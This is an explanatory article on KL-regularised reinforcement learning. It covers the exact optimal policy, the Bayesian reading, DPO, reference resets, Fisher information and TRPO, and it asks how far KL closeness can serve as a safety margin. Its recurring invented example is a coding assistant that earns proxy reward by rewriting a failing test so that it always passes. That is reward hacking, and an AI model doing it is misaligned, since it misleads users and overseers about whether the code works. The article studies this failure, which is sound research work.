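# KL regularisation toward a reference model: the trust region it creates, its Fisher geometry and its limits as a safety margin

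## Fine-tuning a model while holding it near a reference

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further to follow instructions, decline some requests or write working code, for example. In one common method, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. KL regularisation discourages the model from drifting far from a frozen copy of itself, usually made just before the reinforcement learning. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the copy.

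The restraint interests people who work on safety because it suggests that if the frozen copy behaves acceptably, a trained model that stays close to it should too. Whether that follows depends on what "close" means when KL is the measure.

### Policies and rewards

A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The notation π(y | x) means the probability of response y given prompt x.

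In this example, a user asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass. A test is a short program that checks whether another program works. The assistant has three possible answers: it can try to fix the fault, ask the user for more detail, or rewrite the test so that it passes no matter what the program does. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Logit before training | Probability before | Probability after | Average reward |
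|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: try to repair the fault | 2.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| B: ask for more detail | 1.61 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C: rewrite the test | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 |

The logits are the model's unnormalised scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Here the exponentials are about 14, 5 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are about 14/20, 5/20 and 1/20. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to all three multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

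The reward in the example is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it doesn't. This is a proxy reward, because training uses it but it only approximates what the designers want, a working program. Repairs succeed four times in five, and a rewritten test always passes. Between the two probability columns, the average reward rises from 0.61 to 0.76, but the share of cases in which the fault is fixed stays at 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56. All of the gain comes from answer C. This is reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what the designers want.

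In much of the work on language models, the proxy is a neural network called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores whose differences predict which answer a person would prefer. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that these comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and only for the kinds of answers that people compared. For other kinds of answers, the reward model extrapolates. Training tends to move the policy toward those answers because they are likely to include some with undeserved high scores.

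The frozen copy is the reference policy, π₀. In the example it is the "before" column.

### Measuring the drift

The KL divergence from the trained policy to the reference is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, averaged under the trained policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ], summed over all responses y.

Answer A contributes zero because its probability has not changed. Answer B contributes 0.10 × log(0.10/0.25), which is negative, and answer C contributes 0.20 × log(0.20/0.05), which is positive and larger in magnitude. The total is about 0.19 nats, the unit of KL when using natural logarithms. Although individual terms can be negative, their sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies assign the same probability to every answer.

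KL is not a true distance, as Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance". One reason is that its value depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose training produces a policy that never asks for more detail and splits the freed probability between A and C in their original ratio. The divergence from the trained policy to the reference is log(1/0.75), or 0.29 nats, but the divergence from the reference to the trained policy is infinite, because the reference gives a quarter of its probability to an answer the trained policy never gives.

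The penalty uses the order of the divergence that gives 0.29. As Lambert describes, the penalty is large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference put little. A policy that always rewrote the test would have a divergence of log 20, about 3 nats, from the reference. The penalty for dropping an answer altogether is much smaller, which matters if that answer is a clarifying question, a warning or a refusal.

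Real models do not choose among whole answers. They write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and apply softmax afresh at each position. The probability of a response is therefore the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Write hₜ for the prompt together with the tokens before position t. Averaging the log-ratio first over the next token and then over everything that came before gives the chain rule for KL:

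KL(π ‖ π₀) = E [ Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ π₀(· | hₜ) ) ],

where E is the average over responses sampled from the trained policy. The sequence KL, the divergence over a whole response, is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

The example confirms this when its three answers are two tokens each: "edit code", "ask user" and "edit test". On the first token, the reference gives "edit" probability 0.75 and the trained policy gives it 0.90, a divergence of 0.072 nats. After "edit", the reference gives "test" probability 1/15 and the trained policy gives it 2/9, a divergence of 0.126 nats. The trained policy produces "edit" first with probability 0.90, so the second token contributes 0.90 × 0.126 = 0.113 nats. After "ask", both policies always continue with "user", so the divergence is zero. The contributions sum to 0.19 nats, as before.

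Dividing the sequence KL by the number of tokens gives the per-token KL, here a little over 0.09. The two figures are easy to confuse, but a small per-token KL can mean a large sequence KL when the response is long. For example, a drift of 0.01 nats per token over a thousand tokens comes to 10 nats, more than three times the divergence of a policy that always rewrites the test.

### The objective

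KL-regularised reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

E [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the proxy reward, the averages run over the training prompts, and β is the strength of the penalty. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference.

With β = 0.1, the trained policy in the example scores 0.76 − 0.02 = 0.74 and beats the reference, which scores 0.61 and incurs no penalty. With β = 1, the trained policy scores 0.57 and falls below the reference. The policy that always rewrites the test scores about −2 when β = 1 but 0.70 when β = 0.1, so under the weaker penalty even a complete hack beats the untrained reference. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a β of 0.1 in one project may constrain the policy more than 0.2 does in another.

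Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best policy in theory puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. In the example, it would always give answer C. They stress that this collapse would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, and nobody would want a language model that could write only one text. With the penalty, the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference, given by an exact formula.

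### How the penalty came into use

The idea came from control theory, where "KL control" refers to problems in which an agent earns reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, then trained a copy of it by reinforcement learning on rewards that encoded rules of music theory, with a penalty for diverging from the fixed original. They did the same with molecules written as strings of characters. They combined data with rewards because hand-written rewards are incomplete, and a model that learns from data alone produces tunes that wander.

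Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human choices among four texts. They argued that the penalty rewards variety, keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and keeps the text coherent and on topic, which labellers judging style were not asked to assess. Samples from a run without the penalty were incoherent, with strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily".

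They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. They therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training to reach it. At each step, a controller computes how far the current KL is above or below the target, as a fraction of the target, caps that fraction at 0.2 in either direction, and scales β up or down by a tenth of the result. So β changes by at most 2 per cent a step, rising when the KL is above the target and falling when it is below. For continuations of 24 tokens, they set the target at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

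An accident in the same project bears on safety because it shows that a pull toward the reference can preserve fluency while the content becomes as bad as the reward can make it. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the model toward natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". This was a single mishap, and they report no KL for it, so it can't show how far a model must drift to behave this badly.

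Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the penalty to train models that summarise Reddit posts, with a supervised model as the reference. They kept two of the earlier reasons for the penalty, that it discourages collapse onto one kind of output and that it stops the policy from producing text too unlike what the reward model was trained on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. They subtracted the penalty at each token, with the stated aim of limiting over-optimisation of the reward model. By the chain rule, these penalties add up to the sequence KL, not a per-token average. A β of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and both 0 and 2 did poorly. Even with the penalty, the model got worse on standard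 language benchmarks, so they mixed some of the original pretraining objective back in to recover the lost performance.

### Two meanings of "trust region"

In optimisation, a trust region is a neighbourhood of a given policy within which an algorithm allows an update or treats it as reliable. The algorithm needs one because it uses responses from the current policy to estimate how much a change will help, and those responses become less informative about the new policy the further it moves. After each update, the neighbourhood moves with the policy.

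Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, takes a similar approach. The version in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the previous policy, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond set bounds, which are 0.8 and 1.2 in the book's sample code. This does not tie the policy to where it started. If answer C, in which the assistant rewrites the test, begins with a probability of 0.05 and grows by a fifth at each of eight updates, it ends above 0.21, more than four times its starting probability, even though every update stays within the bounds.

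A KL penalty toward a fixed reference complements a limit on each update by penalising the policy's total drift from that reference. It does not limit the size of any single update. It does not cap total drift either, because the policy will move further from the reference wherever the reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty. In 2016, Jaques and colleagues distinguished their fixed prior from that of an earlier method, which used the policy from the previous iteration.

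Recent textbooks nevertheless call the KL penalty a trust region. Bista writes that "The KL term is the trust region of RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Zhao calls it a "trust-region penalty", though he also says that β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, and he treats PPO's clipping separately as a way to limit update size. In a passage on recipes that drop the penalty, a slide in Lambert's *Lecture 10* groups the two terms as "trust region / KL pen." Lambert then distinguishes between drift from the policy that generated the samples and drift from the initial model.

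Using "trust region" for both cases is harmless as shorthand, but it hides a difference in what is trusted. Inside an optimiser's trust region, one can trust an estimate of how much the next update will raise the reward. If the reward is a poor proxy, that estimate may be excellent and the update still harmful. Near a reference policy, one would like to trust the model's behaviour. This is a much stronger requirement, and KL doesn't guarantee it because its formula compares probabilities and has no term for harm.

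### Three claims behind the safety reading

Treating a small KL as a safety margin relies on three claims. The first is that the penalty keeps the policy near the reference, and the scatter that Ziegler and colleagues saw at equal β is an early sign that it does so only loosely. The second is that nearness has a known local geometry, which the Fisher information matrix provides by showing which small changes to the logits increase the KL a lot and which increase it little. The third is that a policy near the reference is safe. This is the most important claim, and the sign-reversal accident puts it in doubt.

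Different kinds of evidence support different claims. A proof covers every policy that meets its assumptions, but researchers still have to check that real training meets them. For example, many results assume that training finds the best policy for the objective. But Ziegler and colleagues, who could estimate the best attainable reward in a simplified task, found that their policies were well short of it after two million samples and came closer only with longer training. Controlled experiments can vary β and hold everything else fixed. When the experimenters also build the "true" reward themselves, they can see it diverge from the proxy, though this means working with small models or artificial tasks.

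Measurements on finished models study real systems, but each describes one model after training, and a correlation between its geometry and its refusals does not necessarily show what would happen under further training. Reports from large training runs show what developers chose to do at full scale. They seldom include a matching run without the KL penalty, and they mostly track reward and stability, so a decision to keep or drop the penalty is weak evidence about safety in either direction.

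## The exact policy that a KL penalty produces

For any prompt, the KL-regularised objective has exactly one best policy, which can be derived in a few lines of calculus. The result holds for any reward, however poorly it matches what the designers want, so it also describes the policy that training would produce if it fully optimised a flawed proxy.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. The task is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximise

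J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

subject to the condition that they sum to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ handles the condition by adding a term, λ(Σ π(y) − 1), after which one can vary each probability separately. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out, setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β ( log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0,

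which rearranges to

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + (λ/β − 1).

The final bracket is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials turns it into a common factor, and the probabilities sum to 1 only if that factor is 1/Z:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales.

A zero derivative doesn't always mark a maximum. Here it does, because the objective is strictly concave when β is positive, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes, so there is only one optimum. Substitution confirms this and yields a useful identity. The formula rearranges to r(y) = β log [ π\*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward in J(π) and collecting the logarithms leaves

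J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Every policy scores β log Z minus β times its KL divergence from π\*, an identity that *GIST* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, also states. Since KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, only π\* reaches the maximum score of β log Z.

In this worked example, the coding assistant has the same reference policy as before, but the three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. This invented proxy is badly wrong because it gives an attempted repair the lowest reward and a rewritten test the highest.

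| Answer | Reference | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 1 | Weight at β = 5 | Optimum at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: try to repair the fault | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.700 | 0.40 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.700 | 0.65 |
| B: ask for more detail | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 × 2.718 = 0.680 | 0.39 | 0.25 × 1.221 = 0.305 | 0.28 |
| C: rewrite the test | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 × 7.389 = 0.369 | 0.21 | 0.05 × 1.492 = 0.075 | 0.07 |
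| Total | 1 | | Z = 1.749 | 1 | Z = 1.080 | 1 |

The log-ratio of π\* to π₀ is r(y)/β − log Z, so the KL divergence is the average reward under π\* divided by β, minus log Z. At β = 1 this is 0.811 − 0.559 = 0.252 nats. At β = 5 it is 0.421/5 − 0.0769 = 0.0073 nats.

### What the formula implies

Answer C has the highest reward, yet at β = 1 it is only about half as likely as answer A, which has the lowest. The reference model makes C 14 times less likely than A, and the reward multiplies C's odds against A by exp(2/β), so C becomes more likely than A only when β is below about 0.76. In general, an answer that is k times less likely than another under the reference model needs a reward advantage of more than β log k to become the more likely of the two.

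If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever finite reward the answer earns. This gives limited protection, because a softmax over finite logits never assigns exactly zero. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the optimal policy can still multiply an answer's probability by up to exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and more than 10²¹ at β = 0.02.

*Redraft, Don't Just Distill* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the reward only marks answers right or wrong, then as β falls toward zero the optimum approaches the reference with every rejected answer removed. The accepted answers keep their relative odds. Suppose that in 100 attempts the reference produces 56 working repairs and 5 rewritten tests, and that the automatic checker accepts both. The limit preserves the ratio of 56 to 5, so the share of rewritten tests rises from 5 per cent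 to about 8 per cent. The hack doesn't take over because it earns the same reward as an honest repair.

The exponential form comes from the direction of the KL divergence. If the penalty is on KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead, the optimum divides each reference probability by a constant minus the reward (*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, 2025). With β = 1 and the same rewards, that optimum is about (0.33, 0.22, 0.44). The rewritten test gets twice the probability it had under the usual penalty.

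A language model must produce π\* one token at a time. According to *GIST*, a token becomes more likely than it was under the reference exactly when it raises the "soft value", which is β times the log of the average of exp(reward/β) over completions sampled from the reference. Treat the answers again as "edit code", "ask user" and "edit test". At β = 1, the soft value starts at 0.559, rises to 1 after "ask", and falls to 0.355 after "edit", since most edits are repairs that get zero reward. The optimum therefore lowers the probability of "edit" from 0.75 to 0.61, but after "edit" it raises the probability of "test" from 0.07 to 0.35. To match π\*, a model has to account at every token for the rewards of all the ways it might complete the response.

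### The penalty as the price of a limit

Developers could cap drift instead of penalising it, by maximising average reward among policies whose KL from the reference is at most Δ nats. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proved that this problem also has a unique solution of the same form, with the exponent set so that the KL equals Δ. In the proof, a Lagrange multiplier on the cap takes the place of β. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same solution for text in which each token depends on the one before.

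In the example, a cap of 0.252 nats gives the β = 1 policy, and a cap of 0.0073 nats gives the β = 5 policy. A cap above about 3 nats has no effect, because even a policy that always rewrites the test satisfies it.

β is the price of the cap in an economist's sense: the rate at which a slightly looser cap would buy extra reward. The first nats buy the most. Moving from the reference to the β = 5 policy raises the average reward from 0.35 to 0.42, nearly 10 units of reward per nat. Moving on to the β = 1 policy raises it to 0.81, at about 1.6 units per nat.

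The KL cap that matches a fixed β depends on the rewards. If the rewards in the example double to 0, 2 and 4 while β stays at 1, the optimum becomes (0.13, 0.35, 0.52) and its KL rises to 1.11 nats, more than four times what it was. For the same reason, under a single β the policy drifts furthest on prompts where the reward separates the answers most sharply. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to reach a target KL in effect searches for the β that matches a cap.

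When rewards are bounded, β guarantees a limit on the KL of any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective. Such a policy's gain in reward must be at least as large as its penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the gain is at most 1, so the KL is at most 1/β, which is 50 nats at β = 0.02.

Yang and colleagues also proved that any policy within the KL cap whose average reward is within ε of the best is within ε/β nats of the optimal policy. Two training methods that both get close to the best reward for a given KL therefore produce similar policies with similar rates of hacking, so a better optimiser won't find a much safer policy at the same KL and nearly the same proxy reward. The bound loosens as β falls. For ε = 0.01, it is 0.01 nats at β = 1 but 1 nat at β = 0.01.

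### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes's rule, which updates a prior distribution by multiplying each probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then rescaling. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π\* is the posterior. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so they assume that rewards are never positive. Any rewards with an upper bound can be shifted to meet this assumption, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves π\* unchanged.

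In the example, subtracting 2 from each reward gives likelihoods of 0.135, 0.368 and 1 at β = 1. If we draw answers from the reference and keep each with a probability equal to its likelihood, we keep about one in four, and the kept answers follow π\* exactly. This requires no training. Korbak and colleagues point out that methods which filter or steer the reference's output have the same kind of target as reinforcement learning.

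Their reading also explains why the KL term belongs in the objective. By the identity above, maximising J(π) means minimising KL(π ‖ π\*), which is variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. They argue that this separates choosing a target from approximating it. If a trained assistant rewrites tests, either the target favours rewriting them or training has failed to approximate a target that doesn't. A better optimiser helps only in the second case.

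The comparison with evidence has limits. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood", since a reward score is not in general the probability of having observed anything. Bayes's rule also doesn't determine β. Because exp(r/0.1) is exp(r) raised to the tenth power, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times, including any mistakes the reward model has made. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings and doesn't yet explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL in other researchers' training runs.

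### How DPO turns the formula around

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula in reverse:

r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z.

For any policy π, this is the reward under which π would be optimal. Computing Z is infeasible because it is a sum over every possible response.

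Comparisons remove the obstacle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of preferences, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z cancels in the subtraction, as Swamy (2025), in *The Information Geometry of RLHF*, shows step by step. If people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss for that comparison is

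−log σ( β log [ π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ] − β log [ π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ] ).

Training raises the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to its reference probability, relative to the same ratio for the other answer. At the start π equals π₀, so both log-ratios are zero and the policy implies a 50 per cent chance for every preference. At the β = 1 optimum in the example, the three log-ratios are −0.559, 0.441 and 1.441. The second and third exceed the first by exactly 1 and 2, which recovers the rewards up to a constant.

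The DPO loss has no KL term and constrains only the answers that people compared. Suppose they compared only A and B. The policies (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) and (0.051, 0.049, 0.90) both fit those comparisons perfectly, because the ratio of B to A is the same in each. The second policy rewrites the test nine times in ten and lies 2.4 nats from the reference. An explicit KL penalty would penalise it heavily, but the DPO loss is the same for both. In a real network, all answers share parameters, so the probabilities of uncompared answers depend on how training generalises. Swamy also cautions that DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model need not end at the same policy.

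### Resetting the reference

Some developers replace the reference policy during training with the current policy, a step called a reference reset. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the effect by assuming that training solves each round exactly. Write πᵢ for the policy after i rounds, and ∝ for "proportional to". Then

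π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ),

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( 2r(y)/β ),

and after i rounds

πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( i · r(y)/β ) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / (β/i) ).

A single round with β/i and the original reference would produce the same policy. In Bayesian terms, each round updates on the same evidence again.

With β = 5 in the example, one round ends 0.0073 nats from the original reference, and five rounds end at the β = 1 optimum, 0.252 nats away. Yet no round moves the policy more than 0.012 nats from that round's own reference, and the five moves add up to only 0.047 nats. The KL divergences of successive steps don't generally sum to the KL between the endpoints, so a training log that records only the KL from the latest reference can badly understate the total drift. Ten rounds reach 1.1 nats, and further rounds approach the policy that always rewrites the test, which earns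 the highest reward. If the reference were never reset, the β = 5 optimum would stay at 0.0073 nats however long training ran.

### The gap between the optimum and a trained model

These results describe π\*, but a finite run of gradient updates may end at a different policy. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a condition that can help check whether training has reached π\*. At the optimum, the reward minus β log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] is the same for every answer to a prompt. In the example at β = 1, this quantity is 0.559 for all three answers under π\*, but 0, 1 and 2 under the untrained reference. Developers can sample several answers to a prompt and measure how much it varies.

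When β is small, a policy can be far from π\* and still score almost as well on the objective. Suppose π\* divides its probability equally among ten correct answers, and training produces a policy that always gives the same one. The trained policy's KL divergence from π\* is log 10, or 2.3 nats, but at β = 0.01 this lowers the objective by only 0.023. Noise in training could easily hide a loss that small. The trained policy is also further from the reference than π\* is, so π\*'s KL from the reference isn't an upper bound on the trained policy's.

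Some models cannot represent π\*. Swamy describes training as a projection onto the policies a model can represent, which seeks the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π\*). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this with bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before, and a reward for valid output. From all eight random starting models, training pushed the share of valid output toward 100 per cent while variety collapsed. Other bigram policies were closer to the target than the trained ones, both in total variation distance and in the KL from target to policy. But the bigram policy closest to the target by that KL produced valid output only 43 per cent of the time on average, so a model this limited could not achieve both validity and variety.

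If the reference gives a correct answer once in a million attempts, the formula can still assign that answer a high probability, but a training run that never samples it gets no reward to learn from. Many practical algorithms also optimise only approximations to the exact objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out. Methods with the same optimum can therefore give different results. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, PPO and DPO reached different trade-offs between reward and KL despite sharing an objective. Ackermann and colleagues found that runs with and without resets, set up to have matching optima, reached similar proxy rewards but different true rewards.

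## The Fisher information of a softmax policy and the region it defines

The exact formula gives the policy that training would reach if it fully optimised the objective. Real training makes many small changes to the policy, and for a small change the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the change in the logits. The Fisher information matrix gives this divergence for every direction of change, so it shows which changes a KL penalty resists and which it hardly resists.

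### What a small change costs

Fix a prompt and write p for the reference policy's probabilities. Suppose training adds an amount δ(y) to the logit of each answer. The new probabilities are

p(y) · exp( δ(y) ) / Z, where Z = E[ exp(δ) ]

and E is the average under p. The log-ratio of new to old probability is δ(y) − log Z.

The KL from the reference to the new policy is the easier order to expand, although the penalty uses the other one. It equals log Z − E[δ]. When δ is small, exp(δ) is close to 1 + δ + δ²/2, so Z is close to 1 + E[δ] + E[δ²]/2. Applying log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 and dropping everything beyond second order gives

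log Z ≈ E[δ] + ½ ( E[δ²] − E[δ]² ).

The bracket is the variance of δ under p. Subtracting E[δ] leaves

KL ≈ ½ Var(δ).

In the penalty's order, the KL is the average of δ under the new policy, minus log Z. The new policy makes answers with a larger δ more likely, which raises the average of δ by about Var(δ). Subtracting log Z leaves Var(δ) − ½ Var(δ) = ½ Var(δ), the same as in the other order. The two KLs first differ in the third-order term, which is a third of the third central moment of δ (a measure of skew) in the penalty's order and a sixth of it in the other.

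Adding the same number to every logit costs nothing, because a constant has no variance.

In matrix form, Var(δ) = δᵀ ( Diag(p) − ppᵀ ) δ. Diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has p(i) · p(j) in row i and column j. The difference is the Fisher information matrix of a softmax policy in its logits. For the coding assistant's reference policy of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, it is:

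| | A: repair | B: ask | C: rewrite test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair | 0.2100 | −0.1750 | −0.0350 |
| B: ask | −0.1750 | 0.1875 | −0.0125 |
| C: rewrite test | −0.0350 | −0.0125 | 0.0475 |

Each row of the Fisher matrix sums to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. The diagonal entries are p(1 − p), and raising one logit by a small δ produces a KL divergence of about half its diagonal entry times δ². The same small increase therefore produces more than four times as much KL divergence for A as for C.

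In terms of probabilities, a small change Δp gives a KL divergence of about ½ Σ (Δp)²/p. Moving two percentage points of probability from A to B gives about 0.0011 nats, while moving them from A to C gives about 0.0043. Under the same Fisher matrix, moving a fixed amount of probability onto a rare answer gives a large divergence, but multiplying a rare answer's probability by a fixed factor gives a small one.

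### Checking the approximation against the exact optimum

At the KL-regularised optimum, the logits differ from the reference logits by r/β, up to a constant. The KL divergence from the reference is therefore approximately Var(r)/(2β²), where the variance is taken under the reference. For the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in the earlier example, this variance is 0.3275.

| β | Quadratic estimate | Exact KL, optimum to reference | Exact KL, reference to optimum |
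|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0073 | 0.0069 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.252 | 0.209 |
| 0.1 | 16.4 | 2.99 | 13.5 |

The estimate is about 10 per cent too low at β = 5 and 35 per cent too low at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it is more than five times the true value, because even a policy that always rewrites the test is only about 3 nats from the reference.

The errors arise because the variance of δ changes along the path from the reference to the new policy. The exact KL in the penalty's order is half a weighted average of this variance, with more weight on the later part of the path. As answer C becomes more common, the variance of the reward rises from 0.33 at the reference to 0.58 at the β = 1 optimum. Half of these values are 0.164 and 0.288, and the exact KL of 0.252 lies between them. At β = 0.1 nearly all the probability ends up on one answer, so the variance falls sharply and the estimate based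 on the variance at the reference is much too high.

The same expansion explains why reward tends to rise with the square root of the KL, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. Near the reference, the gain in average reward is about Var(r)/β and the KL is about Var(r)/(2β²), so the gain is about √(2 · Var(r) · KL). At β = 5 this predicts a gain of 0.069, and the true gain is 0.071. The argument holds only near the reference, but training runs often move several nats away from it.

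### From logits to network parameters

Training changes a network's parameters, and these change the logits. If a small parameter change Δθ alters the logits by JΔθ, where J is the matrix of slopes, the cost becomes

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F(θ) Δθ, with F(θ) = Jᵀ ( Diag(p) − ppᵀ ) J.

For a language model, the chain rule adds these matrices over token positions and averages them over prompts and sampled text.

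Suppose one parameter raises the logit of B by 1 and that of C by 2 per unit, and another raises only C's logit, by 1 per unit. Their Fisher entries are 0.3275 and 0.0475, so a small change in the first parameter produces about seven times as much KL divergence as an equal change in the second. The distance the parameters have moved is therefore a poor measure of how far the policy has moved.

The Fisher matrix also depends on which prompts go into the average. If a parameter change affects only the answers to prompts containing a certain phrase, and that phrase never occurs in the training prompts, the change adds nothing to the measured KL, even though it can make those answers entirely different from the reference model's.

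### The natural gradient

*Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) presents ordinary gradient descent as a trust-region method that finds the best small step of a given length, weighting all parameters equally when measuring length. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998, measures length with the Fisher matrix F. If g is the gradient of the average reward, the ordinary step follows g and the natural step follows F⁻¹g. Sham Kakade applied the natural gradient to reinforcement learning in 2001.

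The three answers show the difference. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a logit is the answer's probability times its reward above average, which gives −0.245 for A, 0.1625 for B and 0.0825 for C. The ordinary gradient raises B's logit about twice as fast as C's, although C has the higher reward, because the reference seldom gives answer C. The natural gradient removes this dependence on probability. It changes the logits in proportion to the rewards, 0, 1 and 2. (The matrix has no ordinary inverse because of the free constant, but all the solutions give the same policy.)

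For the same small KL, the natural step gains about 11 per cent more reward than the ordinary step, but it also raises the probability of a rewritten test 2.5 times as much. The amount of reward hacking that a given KL limit permits therefore depends on the direction of the step.

A penalty gives the same direction as a limit. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, set out, subtracting λ times the KL from the previous policy turns the objective for a small update into

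gᵀΔθ − (λ/2) Δθᵀ F Δθ,

whose best step is F⁻¹g/λ. The penalty shrinks steps in directions that change the policy's output a lot and allows longer steps in directions that change it little.

If every answer has its own free logit and the update starts from the reference with λ = β, this step moves the logits by r/β, which gives exactly the KL-regularised optimum. This holds even when β is small and the quadratic estimate of the KL is badly wrong, because the linear estimate of the reward is also wrong and the two errors together don't move the maximum. In a network with shared parameters, the step generally only approximates this optimum.

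### Trust region policy optimization

In 2015, John Schulman and colleagues built an algorithm on this geometry called trust region policy optimization (TRPO). In each round, the current policy generates a large batch of experience. The algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward, subject to a limit ε on the average KL from the old policy to the new one. The new policy replaces the old one, and the next round's limit is measured from it.

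To compute the step, TRPO estimates the gradient g and solves Fs = g for the direction s. It uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving linear equations that needs only the products of F with particular vectors. This avoids forming the full matrix, which would have about 6 × 10¹⁷ entries for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues trained. TRPO then scales the step so that the quadratic estimate of the KL equals ε. It computes the actual KL and the estimated reward at the new point, and shortens the step until the KL is within the limit and the reward estimate has improved.

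The last check guards against error in the quadratic estimate. In the coding example, with a KL limit of ε = 0.01, the scaled step moves the logits by 0.247 times the rewards. The true KL from the old policy to the new one is 0.0107 nats, about 7 per cent over the limit, so the algorithm would shorten the step.

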